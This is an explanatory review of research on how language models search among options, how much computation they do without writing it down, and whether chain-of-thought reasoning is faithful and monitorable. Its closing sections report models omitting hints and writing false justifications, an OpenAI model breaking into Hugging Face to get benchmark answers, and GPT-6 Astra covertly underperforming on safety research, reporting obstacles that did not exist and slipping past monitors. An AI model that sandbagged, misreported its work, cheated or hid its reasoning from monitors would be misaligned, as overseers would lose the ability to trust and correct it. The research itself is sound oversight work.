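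| System | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.8% | 4.4% |
| Unguided tree search | 5% | 1% |
| KataGo | 49% | 43% |

When given four moves to choose from, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 52% of the easy problems and 34% of the hard ones. It could often recognise a good move that it would not have proposed. In failed attempts, models often did not consider the right move at all, or considered it only briefly and dropped it while they checked others.

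Bai and colleagues also scored how efficiently each system searched. Half the score depended on how little effort the system put into wrong moves, and the rest on how early the right move appeared. On hard problems without a list, Gemini scored 15.4, Kimi 10.4, the unguided search 13.4 and KataGo 41.5. Since every part of the score depends on the right move, a model that doesn't know Go well will score badly however sensibly it organises its search.

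Later models can also stop too soon. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gave agents up to 180 minutes per research problem, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT-6-series models ended most attempts within minutes. When made to continue, Sonnet solved 4 problems instead of 0 and GPT-6.1-sol solved 7 instead of 2, though most of Sonnet's attempts stalled.

### Search built around the model

A program can make up for some of this by running the model many times and selecting from the results. The simplest method is a vote, which doesn't require judging the reasoning. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question several times and the most common answer was taken as final, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting works only if different attempts can arrive at exactly the same answer, and it fails when most of them make the same mistake. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that repeated attempts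 by one reasoning model are often highly redundant, so 16 attempts may contain far fewer than 16 different ideas.

When a task has its own evaluator, a system can use it to score candidate solutions. *SHELDON* (2026) describes a system that submits complete solutions to the evaluator, then either refines an existing hypothesis or tries a new one. At the same cost, it covered a wider range of solutions than the methods it was compared with.

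A conventional planner can also do the search in place of the language model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests language models in a system built on PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. With this system, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four test sets and more than 90% in the fourth, but it did much worse on its own. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the system, so how much the outside search helps depends on the model.

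Companies already sell systems that consider many options at once. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers paying $250 a month. It starts several agents on the same question in parallel, which takes much more computation than a single agent, according to OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI*. Google says in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* that Gemini generates many ideas at once, considers them together and may revise or combine them before answering. Gemini therefore weighs the ideas itself, but Google doesn't say there how many it weighs or how it scores them.

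A later version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Parallel thinking can't account for the whole difference, because the underlying model had changed too.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, can run parallel subagents, copies of the model that each work on a task (*Behold Mythos!*). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a team of subagents scored 93.3%, more than any single agent, according to Anthropic's own documentation as relayed in Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*. A team searches among alternatives if its agents produce rival answers or plans and something then scores these and picks one. If each agent looks through different websites, the team is dividing up the work instead.

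### How much of the comparison people can see

Capable AI systems therefore routinely choose among several options, both within one chain of thought and across parallel attempts. Outsiders can see only some of this, because companies with closed models usually publish summaries of the reasoning, which can leave out the options the model rejected. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 13 of their 27 models for this reason, and Bai and colleagues caution that Gemini's summaries are not a complete record of its computation.

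When a program runs the search, its operator can record every candidate, score and choice, though the user may see only the selected candidate. If a language model does the scoring, the record will contain the scores but not necessarily the model's reasons, and any reasons the model writes may not reflect how it chose the scores.

Even a full chain of thought can omit part of the search. The written searches in *Stream of Search* included the steps, the dead ends and the checks against the target, but Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the scores that had guided the programs, so the model had to learn which branches looked promising. In the later experiment with Qwen, the model stopped writing out some of its evaluations without being told to. Early in training it wrote verdicts, for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it wrote one attempt after another and stopped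 when it reached the target. It still distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but now did so in its activations.

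## How much search can a model do without writing it down?

A model can do a short evaluation without writing it down, as Qwen did in Countdown, because it can check a sum in one forward pass. A long search is harder to do this way because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each step that builds on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer. When the model processes the next token, it can use activations from earlier tokens, but each layer receives only what lower layers produced. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only as a written token.

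Small models trained on the right problems do search within these limits, and newer designs let a model do more computation between tokens. But nobody has yet shown a deployed model comparing many plans without writing them down.

### Counting the steps in a forward pass

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations a model can carry out between one readable output and the next. Operations that run at the same time count only once. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at the same time, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two sums. Google's Gemma 3 27B has an opaque serial depth of at most 11,662 per token.

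Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different counting rules and give an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token within a layer), and S is the number of tokens in the text. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the text's length adds only 60, while doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

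If the 60-layer model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry a calculation through 10,000 passes, or roughly 50 million sequential operations. The opaque depth is still 5,160, because a readable token interrupts the chain after every pass.

Theorists have proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and no written steps can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve, meaning circuits whose depth stays constant or grows very slowly as the input gets longer. Some planning probably needs deeper circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have uncertain results. Shallow circuits cannot do this in general if certain widely believed conjectures are true.

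Writing out steps lifts the limit. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main results. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model gains little if the number of steps it may write grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if the number grows in proportion to the length. Li and colleagues (2024) proved that with enough written steps, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve. These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do as inputs grow without limit. They don't settle how much a particular model can do in one pass, or whether training would find the right weights.

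### Small transformers that search in one pass

A model can examine many options even if it can take only a limited number of steps in sequence, because each layer works on every token at once. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) studied how small transformers use this parallelism. The model received a graph (here, a set of points joined by one-way links), a start and a goal, and had to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal.

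The researchers traced the computation in a trained model and found that it searched from every point in parallel. Each point's token stores a set of points reachable from there, and each layer enlarges the sets by merging them. At first, each token holds the points one link away. If A can reach B and B can reach C, the next layer adds C to A's set, so the sets now cover two links. A second merge covers four links. A third covers eight, enough to reach a goal that would take eight layers to reach at one link per layer.

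*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proved that a simplified transformer can triple its reach with each layer, so four layers can handle graphs up to 81 links across. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses a doubling argument, which splits each path of up to 2r links into two parts of at most r links each.

If the model picks its first step by checking which neighbour's set contains the goal, it is searching. It has several candidates and a score for each, though the score only indicates whether the candidate reaches the goal. It doesn't need to store complete routes or rank them by length or total edge weight.

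Whether a model learns this procedure depends heavily on its training data. Saparov and colleagues first trained a six-layer model on ordinary random graphs, where the goal is usually one or two steps away. It did badly on problems that needed five steps, although its training had included some. A model trained on graphs that ruled out shortcuts and had an even mix of distances was almost perfect. A model trained on problems of up to 12 steps could also solve problems with 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

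Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier to learn, but it still had trouble with large graphs. Ye and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A model learns the real algorithm from graphs it has enough layers to search, but on harder graphs it learns a heuristic based on how many links each point has. Training data with too many hard problems can therefore prevent a model from learning a search it has enough layers to run.

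### How far large models get without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested larger models on star-shaped graphs. Several branches of equal length lead away from a centre, and the target lies at the end of one of them. The model must name the first point on that branch without writing anything else. The branches look alike near the centre, so nothing there shows which one leads to the target.

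The researchers trained each model on branches of one length at a time and told it only the right answer, so it couldn't start with easy cases and work up to harder ones. They could not train GPT-5.4, so they put solved examples in its prompt, with its reasoning turned off.

| Model | Longest branch solved better than chance |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 3 |
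| Qwen3-32B | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 7 |

The test behind these figures was lenient, since a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Larger models handled more branches much better than smaller ones did, but longer branches only slightly better. In contrast, models that learned to write out the steps could solve problems with branches of length 20 after only 20 training updates.

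The limit is partly a failure to learn searches that the model could carry out. Models trained on branches of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, but some trained on shorter branches could solve those lengths. In another test, the researchers taught the small transformer to write its steps and then gradually removed them, and it learned to solve two branches of length six without writing its steps. Saparov and colleagues' models also went further because their training mixed short and long problems. But GPT-5.4 also had broad training, and it still stopped at seven.

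The models may have looked ahead without comparing branches, by tracing a single route back from the target to the centre. In the small transformer, attention was concentrated on the correct branch and moved from the target towards the centre. Many of the large models' mistakes fit the same method, because they named a point on the correct branch that was too far from the centre, as if they had stopped tracing early.

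Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in December 2025 that, without writing any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people about 3.5 minutes. This time had been doubling every nine months, and would reach roughly nine minutes by December 2026 if the trend continued. For some models, Greenblatt repeated the problem five times in the prompt because that raised their scores. Repetition gives a model more tokens to work on in parallel but no more layers.

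The mathematics result shows that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, but it is hard to convert this result into a number of search steps. A problem can take a person minutes because the arithmetic is slow, and a model may recall in one step what a person has to work out.

### Feeding back a thought instead of a word

One way around the limit is to let the model skip the written token, as Meta researchers did in 2024 with Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Normally, a model's top layer produces a vector h, a long list of numbers, which the model uses to choose a token. The vector for that token becomes the next input. Coconut feeds h itself back in instead. After a set number of these continuous thoughts, the model goes back to ordinary text and writes its answer.

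This keeps information that a token would discard. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas h contains 768 numbers even in a model as small as GPT-2. It also removes the readable token between passes. If the 60-layer model from earlier ran 100 continuous thoughts in a row, its opaque depth would rise from 5,160 to 516,000.

Zhu and colleagues proved that a continuous thought can also hold many branches of a search at once. Suppose a graph has links from A to B and C, B to D, C to E, and E to F. A separate link runs from G to H. The model has to say whether A leads to F or to H.

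| Continuous thought | Points in the vector |
|---|---|
| Start | A |
| First | A, B, C |
| Second | A, B, C, D, E |
| Third | A, B, C, D, E, F |

Each point has its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Each thought is the sum of the vectors for every point reached so far, scaled to length 1. The third thought contains six points, each with a weight of 1/√6, or about 0.41. Its dot product with the vector for F is 0.41 and with the vector for H is 0, so the answer is F. A written chain of thought would have to name one point at a time, and it might follow B to D and then have to go back.

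Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can search a graph using at most as many continuous thoughts as there are links between the graph's two farthest points. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that write out their reasoning, the best known method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points, though a faster one may exist. In their experiments, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts beat a 12-layer model that wrote its reasoning. They trained the two-layer model only on the best path, but its thoughts came to include other branches.

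The vector records that F is reachable, which is enough for this task, but it doesn't record the route or its length. A model choosing between two plans that both reach the goal would need to keep more information.

### Do trained models really hold several branches?

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) looked for these combined thoughts in three kinds of model and found signs of them only in small models trained from scratch on the task.

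The researchers first tried Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training. It feeds a model a blend of several likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. After the first few layers, QwQ-32B processed the blend almost exactly as it would have processed the most likely token alone, partly because the blends usually consisted almost entirely of one token. They also suggest that ordinary training teaches models to commit to a single next token.

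They then took models that had already learned to write text and trained them further with Coconut's method, on logic puzzles that Coconut's creators had designed to reward exploring several paths. GPT-2 solved 99.0% of the puzzles, both with its continuous thoughts and with all of them removed. Across four models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The final answer already dominated the first thought, so the models had apparently found a shortcut to the answer and then repeated it.

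Models trained from scratch did depend on their thoughts. Without them, a two-layer model's accuracy on a simplified version of the puzzles fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so removing the thoughts probably disrupted the model in other ways. The content of the thoughts is better evidence, since they gave weight to the correct next point and to other possible ones. Wider vectors improved accuracy much more than extra layers did, as one would expect if many points have to share one vector.

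In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared four training methods on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Coconut and CODI use weak supervision, which mostly checks the final answer. SIM-CoT and CoLaR use strong supervision, which trains the model's latent thoughts to match written steps.

On the logic puzzles, removing the thoughts cut CoLaR's accuracy to about 50% but barely changed the other methods' accuracy. On school mathematics problems, all four methods did better with more thoughts but still used shortcuts. The Llama model trained with CODI solved around 30% with no thoughts. Trained with Coconut instead, it solved about 34% normally and about 20% when the researchers added heavy random noise to its thoughts.

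Cui and colleagues found single thoughts that held several candidates for the next step. But the models dropped some candidates before exploring them properly, whereas the breadth-first search in Zhu and colleagues' proof keeps every branch. Strong supervision made models rely more on their thoughts but reduced the range of alternatives those thoughts could hold, while weak supervision had the opposite effect. None of the four methods produced a model that both depended on its thoughts and used them to explore many branches thoroughly.

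### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth adds silent computation without removing the written tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers:

1. The model turns the text into vectors and runs them through all 22 layers.
2. It feeds the results back into the first layer and runs them through the same 22 layers again, with the same weights.
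3. It then outputs probabilities for the next token, as any language model does.

The input has now been through 44 layers of computation, although the model stores weights for only 22. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. A research model by Geiping and colleagues has two layers, then four that repeat, then two more. With 32 loops, its input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. On some tests the model stopped improving after about eight loops, but its results in mathematics and programming improved with more.

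Looping suits search because search repeats the same operation, which a looped transformer, like the Sokoban network, has to learn only once.

Looping adds much less depth than continuous thoughts do. A loop ends when the model writes its next token, so running the 60-layer model four times per token would raise its opaque depth from 5,160 to 20,640, no matter how much it wrote. More loops also take more computation, and Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because a third added little.

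Some designs are harder to classify. A full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary tokens but also passes its top-layer vector to the next step, so it can carry out a long calculation that doesn't appear in its text. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that DiffusionGemma's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if people can't read what it passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

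### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Shortly before the release, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, an article in The Information, reported that a new technique improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Raschka, the article identified the technique as recurrent depth and relied on inside information.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied looping there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its reasoning models can produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and reports that Astra's is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Pachocki attributed the general decline in monitorability to causes other than the architecture.

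Some press reports went further. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026) presented looping as a fact and added that OpenAI researchers had said they limited it to keep the reasoning legible. The article also describes looped transformers as producing no readable text except the final answer. That is wrong in general, since a looped model can also write a chain of thought. *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) claimed that the model does more of its thinking beyond human oversight, which may be true but doesn't follow from Pachocki's statement.

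Outside experts have tried to work out what the statement implies. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping but says OpenAI might have added ordinary layers instead. An online post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, guesses three or four loops. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert these estimates into a number of steps.

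Even a known limit might not be very reassuring. The post quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked experts on circuit depth about this kind of argument and heard that a limit has to be very low to rule out much. The merging algorithm shows why. If each layer doubles the reach of a search, going from 10 layers to 20 extends it from about a thousand links to about a million. The results on star graphs show that actual models fall far short of that, but the shortfall comes from what they have learned and could shrink with better training.

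Greenblatt worries that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now and could raise it later with little or no retraining. Geiping and colleagues' model can run with different numbers of loops because the number varied during training. Whether Astra could do the same is not public.

### What would show silent comparison in a deployed model?

Of the results here, GPT-5.4's success on branches of length seven comes closest to showing silent search in a deployed model, but the model could have succeeded by tracing back from the target. The research on continuous thoughts used small models trained for particular tasks. The reports about Astra cover how much computation it can do between tokens, but not what it uses that computation for. The strongest sign that a released language model holds alternatives in mind without writing them down is still Claude 3.5 Haiku's pair of rhymes, though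 nobody has found that the model scores them.

An open looped model such as Ouro would allow a better test. Researchers could give it maps on which several routes of different lengths reach the goal, so that finding one route is not enough. They could then read which first step it ranks highest after each of the four loops. If it compares routes, the shorter one should overtake a more obvious one over the loops, and changing the activations that represent a route's length should reverse the choice.

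## Does written reasoning show how the model decided?

A model can do part of its work without writing it down, so its chain of thought may leave out what determined its choice. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects the process that produced the answer, and monitorable to the extent that an observer can use it to infer how the model behaves, such as whether it will break a rule.

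Reasoning models often leave causes of their answers out of their written reasoning, and they often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. Even so, observers who read the reasoning usually detect more misbehaviour than observers who see only the actions. That advantage is smaller with OpenAI's latest models.

### Omitting a cause but revealing the act

Suppose a language model steers the delivery robot, and a user remarks that the hospital is probably the best stop. The model writes that the hospital is worth 9 points, so it should go west, and it goes west. If the model would have gone east without the remark, its reasoning leaves out a cause and isn't fully faithful. Anyone who reads the reasoning before the robot moves can still tell where the robot is about to go. But the same text doesn't show whether users can sway the model, so monitorability depends on what the observer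 wants to know.

An observer can also misjudge reasoning that does reflect the model's process. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Removing a direction associated with identifying a flaw from the model's activations changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the step the model wrote about affected its answer. Three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the right answer, then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their joint verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by always answering "correct".

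In their other study, a monitor could tell whether a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a mechanism behind the change. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning text may not have helped the monitor.

### Hints that models used but did not mention

Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was probably a cause, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers also rewarded models for choosing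 wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and did not mention the hints.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint towards option C might lead a model to examine C first and find a good argument for it. The model would rely on the argument it wrote down, even though it never mentioned why it started with C. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. So the 25% and 39% are good estimates of how often these models named a particular cause, but they may understate how much of the decision process the written reasoning reflected.

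Written reasoning can also look careful but miss the fact that matters. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, told Qwen3-8B that the user wanted to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts, although the car has to be at the car wash. Letting it reason in writing barely helped. In one attempt, its reasoning mentioned that the car might already be near the car wash, but didn't settle the point.

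Jo takes this as a sign that the model had committed to an answer and was defending it. But the model might have reasoned badly without choosing an answer in advance, in which case the text would accurately record its mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when a model settles on its answer.

### Signs of a decision before the first written word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a simple choice, whether a model calls a software tool or replies without one. They recorded the activations of two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, at the end of the prompt, before the models wrote any reasoning. A probe trained on these activations predicted the later choice with a score above 90% for both models on two sets of tasks. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random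 case without one, so guessing would give 50%.

The probe's predictions became less accurate soon after the reasoning began, then almost perfect by the end. The early prediction agreed with the final one more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the probe had misread the early activations or the model changed its decision as it wrote.

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, the researchers calculated the average difference between the model's activations in tool and no-tool cases, then added it to the activations or subtracted it. They report that this flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the tasks. Doing the same with a direction taken from an unrelated task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When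 the researchers altered its activations, it reasoned that the user must want to set the volume, and set it to 100.

The steering results show that the signal influences the choice and that models often justify a choice researchers imposed, but not that the models had finished deciding before they wrote anything. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote, so the steering could have taken effect at any point in the reasoning. Writing also seems to have affected the choice. On one set of tasks, the strongest steering towards a tool changed Qwen's choice in 62% of cases when it reasoned in writing and 29% when it didn't. The probe may have detected whether the prompt offered a suitable tool, which would often be enough to predict what the model would do.

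### The sentence after which the answer stops changing

The results differ on harder questions. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. They excluded questions that a model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and kept only cases where writing out its reasoning made the model much more confident.

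Confidence usually rose in one jump. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the point where this jump occurs the commitment boundary. Google's Gemma 4 26B usually reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The reasoning after that point often included checks and expressions of doubt, but the answers stayed the same.

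The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics by up to 5 in either direction, then had the model answer again.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer after altering the text up to the boundary | Same answer after altering only the later text |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text has some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers, but the model had already reached its answer without that text.

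The text before the boundary often records a real comparison. In many of the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b first became confident in one or more answers that it later dropped. These chains of thought were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem again, it tended to consider the same wrong answers.

These findings are compatible with those on tool use. A model can often decide from the prompt alone whether to call a tool, while Scalena and colleagues left out questions that needed no reasoning. A model may therefore settle easy choices before it writes and hard ones partway through.

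Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the timing from the model's own probabilities. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, with the verdict on the last of five lines. At each token they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of writing each verdict at that point. They counted the answer as settled once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and the preferred answer never switched again. Across this task and three variations, the answer settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. The model also settled early on wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues dated the verdict's appearance with a program that looks for the verdict itself, so a person following the arithmetic might have known it sooner. Steering the activations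 changed δ but didn't reliably change what the model wrote.

### A probe may be reading the next word

Many probe studies assume that a model has decided on an answer once a probe can read that answer from its activations. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that the probe may instead be detecting a word the model is about to write. When a model is about to write "bakery" in a list of options, its activations must contain the information it needs to write that word, so a probe may detect "bakery" even if the model goes on to choose the hospital.

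They tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, at the token just before the text first named a wrong candidate. One probe was trained to predict the candidate about to appear, and another to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was 96.6% accurate, against 23.4% by chance, while the probe for the final answer was 22.1% accurate, against 18.6% by chance. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. In Qwen, the final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens beforehand to 86% one token beforehand.

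The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The final answer was readable before the model had mentioned any option. The model, the task, the type of probe and the positions probed all differed between the two experiments, and the researchers couldn't identify which difference caused the reversal. They tried to separate these factors by testing two models on both tasks, but some probes did not train reliably, so the comparison remained incomplete.

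Their criticism therefore changes what researchers can conclude from a probe, but the earlier measurements stand. Scalena and colleagues located the commitment boundary by cutting the text, and neither that finding nor Zhang and colleagues' timing relies on a probe. Esakkiraja and colleagues did use a probe, but they read the activations before the reasoning began, when the tool call was still far off, so the probe is unlikely to have picked up a word the model was about to write. Their steering results also stand, but the probe alone doesn't show that the model had already decided. Probes that can read an answer only near the end of the reasoning, as in the digit-counting experiment described earlier, are more open to the criticism, because the model may just be about to write the answer.

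### Why reading the text still helps

Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks because one forward pass allows too few steps in sequence. Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on Han and colleagues' puzzles when it answered directly, but got 51% right after writing out its reasoning. When a model needs written steps to reach an answer, those steps probably show something about how it got there, even if they leave out other influences.

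In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measures how much an observer can infer. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI describes three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests add something to the task, such as a hint, and ask whether it influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions and ask which steps the model took.
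- Outcome tests ask about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the resulting reasoning also helped. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so outsiders can run many of these tests.

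A real incident also suggests that written reasoning is useful for monitoring. An OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught this if it had been running.

But reading the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and a monitor may also accept a plausible justification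 for an action it would otherwise have questioned.

### GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran an updated version of the 2025 tests on both models. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and also when the monitor saw both the reasoning and the actions. It scored higher when the monitor saw only the actions.

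Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and it often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long texts of equal length. This suggests that the main problem was missing information rather than false information.

Some of the decline remained at longer lengths. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them independently of that information. This is similar to the example of the robot that went west after the user's remark. Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the added information more often than Sol's did, which is one reason the monitor of actions and outputs did better.

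OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more than earlier models when it isn't allowed to reason in writing. It cites UK AI Security Institute results which suggest that the length of task Astra can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra also has much more control over its chain of thought. When told to write its reasoning in a certain way, such as only in lowercase letters, it complied in 60.9% of texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This control makes the text less trustworthy as evidence, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it for other purposes.

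Astra still seems limited in its ability to hide its reasoning on hard tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that the model can hide the reasoning needed for a task inside unrelated text. The risk may therefore lie mostly in tasks that Astra can do with little reasoning.

Later work at OpenAI found a case in which the written reasoning seldom showed a decision to underperform. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in their own work, where Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of those sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it, according to the passages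 quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The reasoning did contain some clues, such as brief ethical doubts. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is harder still to monitor in some tests, as thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

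### Capability or architecture?

Astra writes out less of its reasoning, which OpenAI says it did not intend, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Researchers disagree about the cause. A more capable model can solve more problems without written steps and makes fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing. If Astra uses recurrent depth, as press reports claim, it may also do more computation before each token and so need fewer tokens.

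Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* that OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to recurrent depth, but he doubts this. Some of the researchers in this debate, including Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

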